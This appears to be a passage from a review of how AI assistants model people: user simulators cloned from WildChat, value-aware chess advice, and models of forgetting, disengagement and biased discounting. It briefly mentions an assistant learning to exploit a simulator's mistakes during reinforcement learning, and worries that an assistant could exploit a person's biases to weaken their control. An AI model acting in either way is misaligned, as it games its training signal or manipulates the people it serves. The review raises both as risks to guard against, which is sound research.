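Developers increasingly train conversational assistants against simulated users. The simulator is usually a general-purpose language model told to play a user, which is cheap and requires no records of people. Suh and colleagues tested whether a simulator trained to imitate real users would produce a better assistant.

The cloned simulator started as Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open language model, and learned from the users' side of about 269,000 English conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with OpenAI's models. Training reduced cross-entropy on the users' words and also taught the simulator when to end a conversation. Nobody had recorded what the users wanted, so another language model summarised the user's intent from each conversation, and the simulator received that summary as its goal.

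The role-playing simulators used the same underlying model without the fine-tuning. Each simulator talked with its own copy of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, for up to five exchanges per conversation. Two other language models judged each conversation on a scale from 0 to 10, and reinforcement learning trained the assistant to earn higher scores. Unlike the judges, the assistant was not shown the user's intent, so it faced the hidden-goal problem of an assistance game. The starting assistant, judges, scoring rules and learning algorithm were the same in every run.

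In the user study, 283 participants worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. For at least five turns, they saw replies from two assistants side by side, picked the better one and continued from it. The assistant trained with the basic role-playing simulator won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant (95% confidence interval 46.5 to 54.9), so the training had no detectable benefit for real users. The assistant trained with the cloned simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant (54.3 to 61.8) and 57.3% of those with the assistant trained with the role-player. Participants often called its replies more natural or more engaged with the conversation, but some preferred another assistant when they wanted something short or in a strict format.

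Suh and colleagues tested more versions on WildBench, a set of 1,024 conversations held out from WildChat. Each conversation has a checklist of about 11 requirements for the next reply, and the assistant that meets more of them wins the comparison. Language models that had no part in the training judged the replies.

| Simulator used in training | Checklist items met | Win rate over untrained assistant, WildBench | Win rate over untrained assistant, real users |
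|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – | – |
| Role-playing model | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-playing model, real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% | not tested |
| Role-playing model, real first message and varied personas | 57.7% | 61.3% | not tested |
| Cloned from real user messages | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Starting from a real user's first message helped more than adding the personas, which included an impatient user, a careless typist and someone who wandered off the subject. The personas added little. The assistant trained with them won 51.0% of direct comparisons against the one trained with the real first message alone, which is within the margin of error.

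That makes the user study harder to interpret, because the cloned simulator also began each conversation with a real first message, while the role-player that people indirectly judged wrote its own. Some of the 57.3% may therefore come from better opening messages rather than better imitation afterwards. On WildBench, the cloned simulator still beat the role-player when both started from real first messages, by 60.0% to 40.0%. But WildBench comes from the same collection as the simulator's training data, which may favour the cloned simulator. A user study that included the stronger role-players would show how much the cloning itself helps.

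Suh and colleagues found that replacing the role-playing model with newer, larger ones of 14 and 32 billion parameters didn't help. The resulting assistants had win rates of 60.0% and 63.3% against the untrained assistant, not significantly different from the earlier 61.3%. A stronger model without records writes more fluently, but real users aren't especially fluent. Cloned simulators did improve with size, and assistants trained with versions of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters had win rates of 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%. The larger clones also predicted real users' words better, which fits the researchers' explanation that a bigger network can learn more about how people write.

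The researchers also paired each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. When the basic role-player played the user, the assistant trained with it scored 88.5 out of 100 and the assistant trained with the clone scored 88.7. When the clone played the user, the scores were 72.9 and 82.5. Testing only with the role-player would therefore have made the two assistants look equally good. In a related comparison, which used the role-player that began from real messages, the gap grew as conversations went on because the cloned user's later messages were harder to handle.

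The cloned simulator's advantage was largest in creative writing, role play and editing. There was no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user. The user study covered only writing, so it provides little evidence about help with code. The assistants were small, with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters, and all the conversations were in English. A much stronger assistant might gain less from practice with realistic users because it already copes with them, or might gain more because it can learn more from them.

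### Simulators that also rate the assistant

Most of these systems need separate judges, because a cloned user writes messages but doesn't rate the assistant's replies. Dissatisfied users often reword their request without saying that they are dissatisfied. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) trained simulators to write a hidden assessment of the assistant's last reply before writing the user's next message. The assessment contains a short thought, a rating from 1 to 5, whether the assistant followed the instruction, and whether the user is about to criticise, praise or do neither.

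WildChat doesn't record what its users were thinking, so Naous and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, infer the assessments from the conversation up to each user message. Of the 238,636 assessments, about 14% preceded a criticism and only 1% preceded praise. The simulator therefore learns to imitate real messages, but it learns the assessments from Gemini's guesses about what users thought.

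Those guesses are somewhat informative. On 909 conversations rated by real users, the ratings from a simulator with 4 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.38 with the users' ratings, compared with 0.24 for a model of the same size given only a role-playing instruction. At 27 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.34, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Adding the hidden assessments also made real users' messages easier to predict at every model size. However, the simulators became slightly worse at criticising replies when real users did, because they left more bad replies uncriticised.

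The clearest gain was in computation, because training needs no separate judge when the simulator's own rating serves as the reward. Naous and colleagues report that one training run took $2.45 \times 10^{19}$ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) with the simulator's ratings, 55% less than the $5.48 \times 10^{19}$ it took with a judge. The two trained assistants were about equally good, meeting 41.4% and 41.1% of WildBench's checklist items respectively, compared with 28.8% for the untrained assistant.

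These numbers also weaken the case for cloning a little. A plain role-playing simulator that supplied its own ratings used $2.10 \times 10^{19}$ operations, fewer than either, and its assistant met 40.5% of the items. The cloned simulator's lead is about one percentage point, whereas Suh and colleagues found a lead of about five over a role-player that also started from real messages. The two teams used different simulators, assistants and judges, so it isn't clear why the results differ. Naous and colleagues did not test their assistants with people.

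### Why the best chess move can be poor advice

An assistant can also use a clone to predict what will happen after it has helped. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that may replace a chess player's move with a better one, after which the player continues alone.

The best move to recommend to a chess player can differ from the one that Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any human, would play, because Stockfish's evaluation assumes perfect play afterwards. Suppose the engine's top move wins by force if the player then finds three difficult moves in a row, and loses otherwise. A player who finds each with probability 0.6 wins about 22% of the time. A quieter move that gives the same player a 55% chance of winning is much better advice, even though the engine rates it lower.

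To find such moves, Narayanan and colleagues trained one network on 256 million positions from online games, with players rated from 400 (near-beginners) to 2800. From the position and the player's rating, the network predicts the player's move, as in ordinary behaviour cloning, and the result of the game if people of that rating continue to play it. The second prediction estimates the human value function, $V^{\pi_H}(s)$, which is the expected result from position $s$ under the human policy $\pi_H$.

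The value of making move $a$ and then leaving the person to play is $Q^{\pi_H}(s,a)$, and the benefit of stepping in is

$$\Delta(s,a) = Q^{\pi_H}(s,a) - V^{\pi_H}(s).$$

If the assistant may step in only once, the best move to suggest in a given position is by definition the one with the highest $Q^{\pi_H}$, and the best time to step in is when $\Delta$ is largest. In practice the assistant doesn't know which positions will come later, so it has to decide whether to help now or wait.

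Narayanan and colleagues first tested the method on simulated players, using 100,000 positions at each of five ratings. Advice based on human values beat Stockfish's advice at every rating, by over 2% for players rated 800 and about 0.3% for players rated 2400. The advantage is smaller for stronger players because they come closer to the perfect play that Stockfish assumes. It also shrinks as the assistant steps in more often, because the human value function assumes that the player will get no further help. For players rated 800, human-value advice remained better until the assistant chose about half the moves. For players rated 2400, Stockfish's advice was better once the assistant chose more than about 5%.

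These simulations used the same clone to choose the advice and to play out the game, so a good result was almost guaranteed. A test with people gives stronger evidence. Twenty chess club players played 600 games, each starting just after a human-like move, Stockfish's move or the human-value move. For players rated below 2000, the human-value move led to significantly better results than either alternative. In the weakest group, it beat Stockfish's move by more than 35 percentage points. Players rated above 2000 did equally well with the human-value move and Stockfish's move.

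Differences this large don't occur in ordinary games. The researchers chose positions where their model predicted a gain of at least 20%, because detecting the average difference could have taken tens of thousands of games. The players also could not reject the advice, and their opponent was the clone. A real player given a quiet move with no explanation might reject it or not understand the idea behind it.

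The clone predicted a gain of at least 20% at every level, but the strongest players gained nothing and the weakest gained far more. Strong players evidently handled the engine's positions better than their clone did. They may have stopped to calculate when they needed to, which a network that only imitates typical moves doesn't do.

### The cost and reach of records

Chess is unusually well suited to learning from records of people. The public archive that Narayanan and colleagues used holds more than 7.5 billion games, everyone in it is trying to win, and the rules never change. Laidlaw and colleagues had only their 18 Minecraft sessions, and most tasks that people want help with are closer to the Minecraft case. Computation is a smaller obstacle than the lack of data. Fine-tuning Suh and colleagues' main simulator took 120 hours of graphics-card time, compared with about 600 for each assistant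 they trained with it. But they could do this only because a large archive of conversations already existed.

Records also cover only the situations people were in. Carroll and colleagues trained a separate clone for every kitchen, and in the two kitchens where the clones played worst, the assistants trained with them had little or no advantage. When Yang and colleagues tested a plain clone in new kitchens, it delivered no soup.

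A less obvious gap is that the records show how people respond to the partners they had, which may differ from how they respond to a new assistant. Carroll and colleagues trained models to imitate people who were playing with other people, then used the models to predict how people would play with a machine. Some of the real participants, who knew their partner was artificial, spent the game testing its limits, and others learned its routes and kept out of its way. The models could not predict either behavior because they were fixed and trained only on human pairs.

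Suh and colleagues cloned their simulator from WildChat users, who were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. To check whether this mattered, they cloned a second simulator from later conversations with different models. The assistant trained with the first simulator scored 82.8 with the second, about the same as with the first, and the next best assistant scored 76.8. This is encouraging, but both sets of users were talking to OpenAI chatbots, so neither simulator is good evidence of how people would treat an assistant that behaves quite differently.

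As reinforcement learning changes the assistant's replies, its conversations become less like those in the records, and the simulated user becomes less realistic. The assistant may then learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. Suh and colleagues' simulator already tended to repeat its previous message, so they had to detect repeats and sample a new message.

They suggest starting simulated conversations partway through real ones and running them for only a turn or two, which gives errors less time to build up. But an assistant trained this way may never learn that a clarifying question now saves trouble four turns later. The alternative is to release the assistant, record how people respond to it and retrain the simulator on the new conversations, much as DAgger does. That brings back the expense simulation was supposed to avoid, so Suh and colleagues propose alternating long periods of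 simulated conversations with occasional rounds of real ones.

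## The case for modelling specific human limits

A clone can reproduce a person's mistakes without modelling what causes them. Suppose someone keeps going back to look into the same room. A clone trained on their past behaviour may well predict the next visit, but choosing how to help also requires knowing why they go. A reminder of what is in the room will save them the trip if they have forgotten, but will annoy them if they simply like the room.

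Many human errors follow patterns. People plan only a few steps ahead, care too little about later rewards, act on false beliefs and stop paying attention to advice they hear too often. An assistant that models these patterns can correct for them. Some of these limits are well documented in real people. For example, *Approximate planning in spatial search* reports evidence that people have a limited planning horizon when they search a space. But researchers have tested nearly all assistants built on models of these limits only with simulated people.

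### A second hidden quantity

The Boltzmann model puts every kind of error into one number, $\beta$. A model of a specific limit adds a parameter for that limit, written $\phi$ here, so the human policy becomes $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, a^R, \theta, \phi)$. The policy now also depends on $a^R$, whatever the assistant has just done or suggested. The assistant knows neither the goal $\theta$ nor the limit $\phi$, so it keeps a joint belief over both:

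$$b_t(\theta, \phi) \propto b_{t-1}(\theta, \phi)\, \pi_H(a^H_t \mid s_t, a^R_t, \theta, \phi).$$

Suppose the assistant is helping someone plan a day trip and suggests a museum on the far side of town. The person may or may not like museums, and may or may not consider places far from the current route. The assistant gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25. Someone who likes museums and will consider distant places accepts with probability 0.9, and everyone else accepts with probability 0.1.

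The person declines. An assistant that ignored distance would cut its belief that the person likes museums from 0.5 to 0.1. An assistant with the joint belief cuts it only to 0.36, because the distance may explain the refusal. It then suggests a nearby museum, which museum lovers accept with probability 0.9 and others with probability 0.1. If the person says yes, the belief that they like museums and the belief that they won't consider distant places both rise to 0.83. Here a well-chosen second suggestion was enough to separate the bias from the goal, but people's actions don't always make this possible.

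The extra parameter makes planning harder because the assistant needs a separate planning calculation for every combination of goal and limit, instead of one for each goal. With 20 goals and 11 possible memory capacities, there are 220 combinations, and another limit with 11 levels raises that to 2,420. Unlike the goal, what a person remembers and how closely they are paying attention can also change from one step to the next. Because of the computation this requires, and because the possible mental states are unlimited, *MindZero* (2026) avoids explicit Bayesian inference and trains a language model to output likely goals and beliefs directly, with their probabilities.

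### Advice for a biased person who may refuse it

*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) studies an assistant that helps someone it has not helped before with a new problem. The assistant has no prior information about the person's goal or biases, and it can only suggest particular actions for them to consider.

In the model, the person first picks an action $a$ on their own, using the Boltzmann formula with values $\hat{Q}$ that include their biases. They then compare it with the suggestion $a^R$ and switch with probability

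$$P(a \to a^R) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta_2\left[\hat{Q}(a^R) - \hat{Q}(a)\right]\right)}.$$

With $\beta_2 = 20$, the person has an 88% chance of accepting a suggestion that looks 0.1 better than their own idea, and a 12% chance of accepting one that looks 0.1 worse. Since $\hat{Q}$ is the person's own estimate, they will often reject an excellent suggestion if their bias keeps them from seeing its value.

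The assistant plans with a version of Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation draws a goal and a bias from the assistant's current belief about the person, plays out the person's reactions to a series of suggestions, and scores the result against that goal. The score also counts what the assistant would learn from each reaction, so the search favours suggestions that people with different goals or biases would react to differently.

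In the first test, 75 simulated travellers each chose which of 100 places to visit within 12 hours. They differed in which of 20 topics interested them and in how much they would spend on admission. About half had an anchoring bias and would not consider adding a place more than 500 metres from the current route. After two interactions, the assistant identified with 95% accuracy whether a traveller had this bias. De Peuter and Kaski compared it with one version that assumed nobody had the bias and another that assumed everybody did. After 11 interactions, the version that inferred the bias produced significantly better trips than either. Earlier in the planning, the bias hardly mattered because there were still good places nearby to suggest.

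In the second test, 20 simulated managers decided how much of each of three products to make in each of 50 periods. Each manager planned for demand somewhat above or below the true average, and the assistant had to infer by how much.

| Help for the simulated manager | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Watches ten decisions, then takes over | 165.6 |
| Advice, assuming pessimism | 173.3 |
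| Advice, assuming no bias | 175.5 |
| Advice, assuming optimism | 179.9 |
| Advice, inferring the bias | 185.5 |
| Takes over, already knowing the true reward | 187.6 |

Most of the improvement came from having an adviser at all. Advice that assumed no bias raised the reward by about 52, and inferring the bias added another 10. Inferring the bias increased processor time per run only slightly, from 2.9 hours to 3.2. In the day-trip test, both versions took about ten hours. Most of the computation goes into simulating a person who is also planning ahead, which both versions had to do.

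These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the simulated people behaved according to the same kind of model that the assistant used. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that they did not test the assistant with a wrong model of the person. They also argue that bad advice usually does no harm, since the person should ignore it.

### How good advice can do harm

*Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) gives a small example in which correct advice can leave someone worse off. Going left earns the user 0.5 and ends the task. Going right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1, so the best plan is to go right twice. An inexperienced user goes left at the first choice and would choose at random if they reached the second. Following advice to go right at the first choice would therefore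 reduce their average earnings from 0.5 to 0.

Now an assistant suggests going right both times. The user follows each suggestion with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. With probability $1-\alpha$ they go left at once and earn 0.5. With probability $\alpha$ they reach the second choice, where the mixture of following advice and guessing earns $\alpha$ on average. The expected reward is therefore

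$$\frac{1-\alpha}{2} + \alpha^2.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.3, this comes to 0.44, less than the user would have earned alone. The advice helps only when the user follows it more than half the time.

An assistant that knows $\alpha$ and the user's habits can plan its suggestions around them, and Dieckow and Murena proved that such suggestions never leave the user worse off than no advice. But $\alpha$ has to be estimated, and in a simulated navigation task, performance suffered most when the assistant greatly overestimated it. As in the example, an assistant that expects people to follow its advice too often sends them to places where they need more advice but don't take it.

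Dieckow and Murena also built an assistant that learns $\alpha$ and the user's habits during the task. For values of $\alpha$ up to 0.3, it did as well as an assistant that knew both from the start. With simulated users who moved at random, it did about as well as one that always suggested the best move for the task, so learning the wrong model did no extra harm in that case. All of these experiments used a toy grid world.

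### People who forget

Someone looking for a mislaid phone may check several unlikely places because they misremember where they last used it. Given what they remember, the search makes sense. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model such a person as a good planner with a bad memory. The person forms a belief about the world from a corrupted memory $\tilde{h}_t$ of what they have seen and done, and then acts well on that belief:

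$$\tilde{b}_t(s) = p(s \mid \tilde{h}_t), \qquad \pi_H(a \mid \tilde{b}_t; \phi) \propto \exp\left(\tau\, Q(\tilde{b}_t, a; \phi)\right).$$

Here $\tau$ plays the same role as $\beta$ in the Boltzmann model, and $\phi$ is the rate of forgetting. The values $Q$ also depend on $\phi$, because a forgetful person can plan around their own forgetfulness.

Zhu and colleagues tested the model in a T-shaped maze. A simulated user starts in a hallway, can look into a room below to see an object, and must then walk to whichever end of the T has the same object. At each step, the user forgets each remembered sighting of the object with probability $\phi$. If $\phi$ is 0.4, a single sighting has a 22% chance of lasting three steps.

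The researchers trained a separate policy for each of 11 values of $\phi$. Users with perfect memory took one look and walked to the correct end. Users with $\phi = 0.4$ stayed for several looks before setting off, and those with $\phi = 0.7$ set off, forgot what they had seen and came back to check. Users who forgot everything immediately guessed without looking. A Boltzmann model of a person with perfect memory would have to treat the extra looks and return trips as random errors.

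To infer $\phi$, the assistant keeps a set of candidate values and, for each one, a set of memories the user might now have. At every step it simulates further forgetting, works out what a user with each memory would probably do, and gives more weight to the candidates that fit the observed action. This approximation, a nested particle filter, is fast enough to use while the person is acting, provided the designer has trained the 11 policies beforehand. An exact calculation would have to consider every possible sequence of memories, and the number of sequences grows rapidly as the task goes on.

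The average error in the estimate of $\phi$ fell by 90% within 45 steps and ended at 0.009 after 100. In one example with a true value of 0.4, the belief stayed split between 0.4 and 0.6 for a while because both rates can lead to similar actions.

Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant that could stay silent, remind the user of the object for a small penalty, or tell them where to go for a larger one. It rarely interrupted users whose $\phi$ was 0.3 or less. It gave moderately forgetful users more of both hints. When $\phi$ was 0.9 or more, it relied more on telling users where to go, because they would have forgotten a reminder almost immediately.

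This seems like sensible help, but the test was easy. The simulated users forgot in exactly the way the assistant expected, and they always believed a reminder. The assistant could also see where the goal was, so it had to infer the user's limit but not what they wanted. Zhu and colleagues report which hints the assistant gave, but they don't compare the users' success with how well users would have done with a simpler assistant.

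### Advice that people stop hearing

A driver whose car warns of a collision every time they pull into their own garage may learn to ignore the warnings, including one that matters. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, treat this as a hidden quantity called engagement, $e_t$, which is the probability that the person follows advice at step $t$. It changes according to how useful the advice has been:

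$$e_{t+1} = \begin{cases} (1-\eta)\,e_t & \text{after advice the person didn't need} \\ e_t + \eta\,(1-e_t) & \text{after advice that prevented a mistake, or after any mistake} \\ e_t & \text{if the assistant was silent and the person was right} \end{cases}$$

The parameter $\eta$ sets how quickly engagement changes. If $\eta$ is 0.3, five pieces of unnecessary advice in a row lower engagement from 1 to 0.17. If the person then faces a hard decision that they would get right 30% of the time alone, perfect advice raises their chance only to about 42%, because they will probably ignore it.

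In the simulations, the person moves between familiar situations, in which they are always right, and unfamiliar ones, in which they are right 30% of the time. The assistant's advice is always correct. In a demonstration of 100 decisions, the person was right 91% of the time with an assistant that used the engagement model to plan ahead, compared with 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. Steyvers and Mayer then varied the settings one at a time. At the default settings, the planning assistant's lead over constant advice was smaller (86.6% against 83.6%), but it grew to six points when engagement changed slowly. The lead disappeared when people also made frequent mistakes in familiar situations, because advising all the time was then the best policy.

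The planned policy looks simple. The assistant kept quiet in familiar situations and gave advice about half the time overall. A designer could write the rule "advise only in unfamiliar situations" without modelling engagement, but Steyvers and Mayer did not include that rule in their comparison. They also had no data from real people. Their model assumes that people can tell whether they would have been right without the advice, which may often be hard to judge.

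Similarly, in Dieckow and Murena's simulations, when users' willingness to accept advice decayed and the assistant could stay silent, it saved its suggestions for critical moments.

### Proposals that are too big to check

Even an attentive person may turn down a good proposal because checking it is too much work. A programmer might accept a small fix but reject a sweeping rewrite that would have been better. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, give the probability of acceptance as

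$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\kappa\left[\Delta V - \rho\, g(d)\right]\right)},$$

where $\Delta V$ is how much better the proposal is by the person's own standards, $d$ is how far it departs from what they have now, and $g$ converts that distance into effort. The hidden parameters are the person's preferences, the cost of checking $\rho$, and $\kappa$, which sets how sharply they respond to the difference.

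Proposals that people are likely to accept are often poor for learning about $\rho$. In one of the paper's examples, a change of size $d$ is worth $d$ to the person, checking it takes effort $d^2$, $\rho$ is 0.5 and $\kappa$ is 1. The person is equally likely to accept or reject a change of size 2, but the answer reveals most about $\rho$ at a size of about 3, which the person would accept only 17% of the time. Everybody finds a very small change easy to check, and nobody accepts a huge one, so responses to such changes don't distinguish one person from another. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the most informative size is always one that the person will probably reject.

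They then built an assistant that plans two proposals ahead and considers how each possible answer would change its belief. When checking took a lot of effort, it brought simulated users to their preferred goal in 51.5% of 200 runs. An assistant that learned the same things about the user but planned only one proposal ahead did so in 21.5%. When checking took little effort, planning further ahead didn't help. The amount of computation also grows with the square of the number of possible proposals. With 100 proposals, two possible answers and 1,000 combinations of user parameters, one decision takes on the order of 40 million calculations.

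### Too many biases and too little data

In most of these studies, the designer told the assistant which limits to look for. It is much harder to know which limits a real person has. Someone who keeps skipping their physiotherapy exercises may care too little about the future, find the exercises painful, doubt that they work or forget to do them. A few dozen observations may fit all four explanations. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* describes the problem of inferring how people plan from what they do as generally ill-posed, because many strategies can lead to the same final decision.

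A limit may not even be constant. According to *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people appear to plan further ahead on some problems than on others, so giving each person one fixed planning horizon could be wrong. A designer could add parameters for all these possibilities, but the person might give up on the assistant before it had learned any of them.

One reply is that the assistant doesn't need the correct explanation, as long as its explanation leads to the right help. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea with a deliberately small model for tasks that take long effort and offer little immediate reward, such as rehabilitating a shoulder. In its "chainworld", the person's progress is a position on a line with recovery at the end. At each step they exercise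 or skip. Exercising takes immediate effort and usually moves them forward, while skipping may set them back or lead them to quit.

The person plans perfectly but may discount the future so steeply that they never reach the goal. Suppose every session brings one step of progress, and quitting is worth nothing. From $k$ steps away, the value of carrying on is

$$\gamma^k G - c\,\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma},$$

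where $G$ is the value of recovery, $c$ is the cost of each session and $\gamma$ is the person's own discount factor. If $G$ is 10, $c$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, carrying on has a positive value only within two steps of the goal. If the assistant can raise $\gamma$ to 0.9 for a moment, perhaps by getting the person to imagine being recovered, they will exercise from as far as six steps away. The assistant should therefore leave people alone when they are seven or more steps away, because nothing it can do will work. It should intervene from six steps to three, and then stop, because the person will finish without help.

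Nofshin and colleagues prove that every chainworld leads to an assistant policy with these three windows, although any of them may be empty. They then define two human models as "AI equivalent" if both call for the same best assistant policy. Let $f$ match each situation in a complex model to one in the small model, and let $g_s$ do the same for the person's actions. The models are equivalent if

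$$\pi_R^*(s, a^H) = \hat{\pi}_R^*\left(f(s), g_s(a^H)\right)$$

for every situation $s$ and previous human action $a^H$, where $\pi_R^*$ is the best assistant policy for the complex model and $\hat{\pi}_R^*$ the best one for the small model.

This condition is much easier to meet than accurate prediction, because the two models can differ on the person's rewards, their discounting and even what they will do next. Nofshin and colleagues prove that any human model whose best assistant policy has the three windows is equivalent to some chainworld, so planning with that chainworld gives equally good help. The result covers patients who become more motivated as they near recovery, patients whose progress has several components that reduce to one distance from the goal, and patients who may drop out suddenly because of a new injury. It doesn't cover a patient who needs encouragement at the start,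 manages alone in the middle and loses motivation just before the end.

The equivalence also helps when data is scarce. A chainworld has 11 parameters, and a few dozen observations probably can't determine them all. But many combinations of parameter values put the windows in the same places, and the assistant only has to find the windows and choose an intervention that works.

### Testing the small model

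Nofshin and colleagues ran 200 trials, each with a simulated person who made 15 attempts at the task. When the simulated people fit the chainworld model, the assistant quickly did as well as one that knew their parameters. A method that learned by trial and error without a human model needed hundreds of attempts to do better than choosing at random. The chainworld model kept its advantage when the simulated world grew to 70 states, because its number of parameters stayed the same.

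The researchers then broke 12 of the model's assumptions that the equivalence proofs do not cover, one at a time, first mildly and then severely. The table shows the assistant's average reward on the sixth attempt for four of these tests. Rewards closer to zero are better, and "best rival" is the best of five methods that don't use the small model.

| How the simulated person differs from the model | Small model, mild | Best rival, mild | Small model, severe | Best rival, severe |
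|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting varies at random | −7.8 | −15.8 | −20.7 | −21.2 |
| Cost of effort varies at random | −14.5 | −14.4 | −36.0 | −33.4 |
| Sometimes chooses the worse action | −7.2 | −16.0 | −24.3 | −23.4 |
| Model has the wrong distance to the goal | −21.2 | −15.6 | −35.8 | −24.5 |

With mild departures, the small model was clearly ahead in nine of the 12 tests. With severe departures, it was clearly ahead in only three and clearly behind in one, where it had the wrong distance to the goal. A designer with limited time should therefore focus on measuring progress well. When the penalty for effort varied, every method did badly, including the one that knew the person's parameters.

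These tests probably make the small model look somewhat safer than it is. The reported results leave out simulated people who would not have reached the goal even with the best possible help. Real people may also break several assumptions at once, and someone has to decide what counts as progress before the assistant can use the model. Nofshin and colleagues say that chainworlds are not psychologically verified, and they leave user studies to future work.

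They also warn of manipulation, since this assistant works by changing how a person weighs the future. They would use it only for people who already have a long-term goal, and would not let it change that goal. De Peuter and Kaski also worry that an assistant with a very accurate model of someone's biases could exploit those biases to weaken the person's control.

### Evidence from real people

The closest experiments with real people tested somewhat different kinds of help. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, used AI to give people feedback on how they reached their decisions. The participants' decisions improved, and the improvement carried over to harder problems in more complex environments. This feedback reduces the person's limit, so they may need less help afterwards, whereas most of the assistants above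 work around a limit that stays the same.

In *Cognitive Exoskeleton* (2025), 80 people did a cognitive task while a display put them under varying time pressure. Those whose display was controlled by a trained agent performed better than those whose display changed at random. Adapting to the person helped, but random changes are a weak baseline. A stronger test would compare an assistant that infers each person's limits with one that has the same information and options but assumes everyone has the same limits.

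## The case for modelling a person who reasons about the assistant

A person who knows that an assistant is trying to work out their goal has a reason to make that goal obvious. For example, a cook who has handled raw chicken may wash their hands more slowly and in plain view when a beginner is watching, so that the beginner learns to keep raw meat away from other food. The fourth kind of human model treats some of the person's actions as messages, chosen partly for what the assistant will learn from them.

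A literal person acts only to do the task, while a pedagogic person also chooses actions that reveal the goal. A literal assistant interprets everyone's actions as those of a literal person, while a pragmatic assistant interprets them as those of a pedagogic person.

### How people act when someone is learning from them

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) tested whether people do this. Participants moved across a grid to one of three goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and others for how well a partner did after watching their moves. Participants could often choose between two equally short routes, one of which also led towards a different goal. Those with a partner took the other, clearer route more often, with an average score of 1.82 out of 3, against 1.05 for the rest.

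In a second experiment, the grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, which gives eight possible sets of rules. People who knew the rules and were only doing the task took efficient routes. People who were showing the rules to a partner wandered over several safe colours and sometimes went round in loops. They returned to a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people only doing the task, but won just as many points. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning program, which assumes that every demonstrator is only doing the task, also learned the rules better from the people who were showing them. So teaching can help an assistant even if its model of the person doesn't include teaching.

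In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) used the same coloured tiles, showed the recorded routes to new participants and asked them which colours were safe. Watching a demonstrator who was showing the rules multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.5. Telling the observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate multiplied the odds by only 1.14. Most of the benefit came from the teacher's behaviour, but a designer controls only how the assistant interprets that behaviour. The demonstrators also believed they were teaching another person, and they might teach a machine differently.

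### What a pragmatic reading adds

In a simulated navigation game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a person's best response to a robot that learns by watching is to teach it, which works better than performing the task as an expert would. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, added a "pragmatic" robot that expects to be taught. In their simulated kitchen, a person wants soup but the robot believes they want salad. Both meals need tomatoes and bread, but only the salad needs spinach. The person takes the same actions with a literal robot as with the pragmatic one, and waits on the second turn. The literal robot does not work out that they want soup. The pragmatic robot infers that somebody who wanted salad would have added the spinach by now, partly to make the plan clear, and switches to soup.

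With four possible recipes and a simulated person whose rationality parameter $\beta$ was 5, the pragmatic robot and pedagogic person cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a literal robot and a person who ignored the robot's beliefs. This comparison changes both the person and the robot, so it doesn't show how much the robot's pragmatic reading contributed by itself. When $\beta$ was 1, the success rates were 29% and 24%, because very noisy actions carry little information however the robot reads them.

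Fisac and colleagues had to solve for the person's behaviour and the robot's reading together, since each depends on the other. This is too slow for most tasks. Lazarski and Fisac instead build a short ladder of models and stop at the fourth:

- H0 is a person who ignores the robot. They follow the Boltzmann formula, with the values they would get by working alone.
- R1 is a robot that assumes it is helping H0. It updates its belief by Bayes' rule and usually takes the action that looks best, with some random mistakes.
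- H2 is a person who expects R1. Before acting, they work out what R1 would believe after each possible action and what it would do next.
- R3 is a robot that expects H2. It updates its belief using H2's policy and takes the best action it can find.

Only R3 acts in the world. It simulates the other three in order to interpret the real person. H2's value for an action $a^H$ is

$$Q^{H2}(s, b, a^H; \theta) = \sum_{a^R} \pi_{R1}(a^R \mid s, b^+, a^H)\, Q^{O}(s, a^H, a^R; \theta),$$

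where $b^+$ is R1's belief after it sees the action, and $Q^O$ is what the pair would earn if the robot knew the goal from then on. An action can therefore be valuable to H2 because it advances the task or because it leads R1 to do something useful.

### The block that means two things

Lazarski and Fisac's example starts with two stacked blocks. The person adds a block and then the robot adds one. Goal 1 requires both new blocks at the side, while Goal 2 requires one at the side and one on top. Each correct placement earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

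Suppose the person puts a block at the side. Under goal 1 this is the only best move, so an almost perfectly rational H0 makes it with probability 1. Under goal 2 both moves are equally good, so H0 makes it with probability 1/2. If R1 gave goal 1 a probability of $b$ beforehand, its new belief is

$$\frac{b}{b + \frac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

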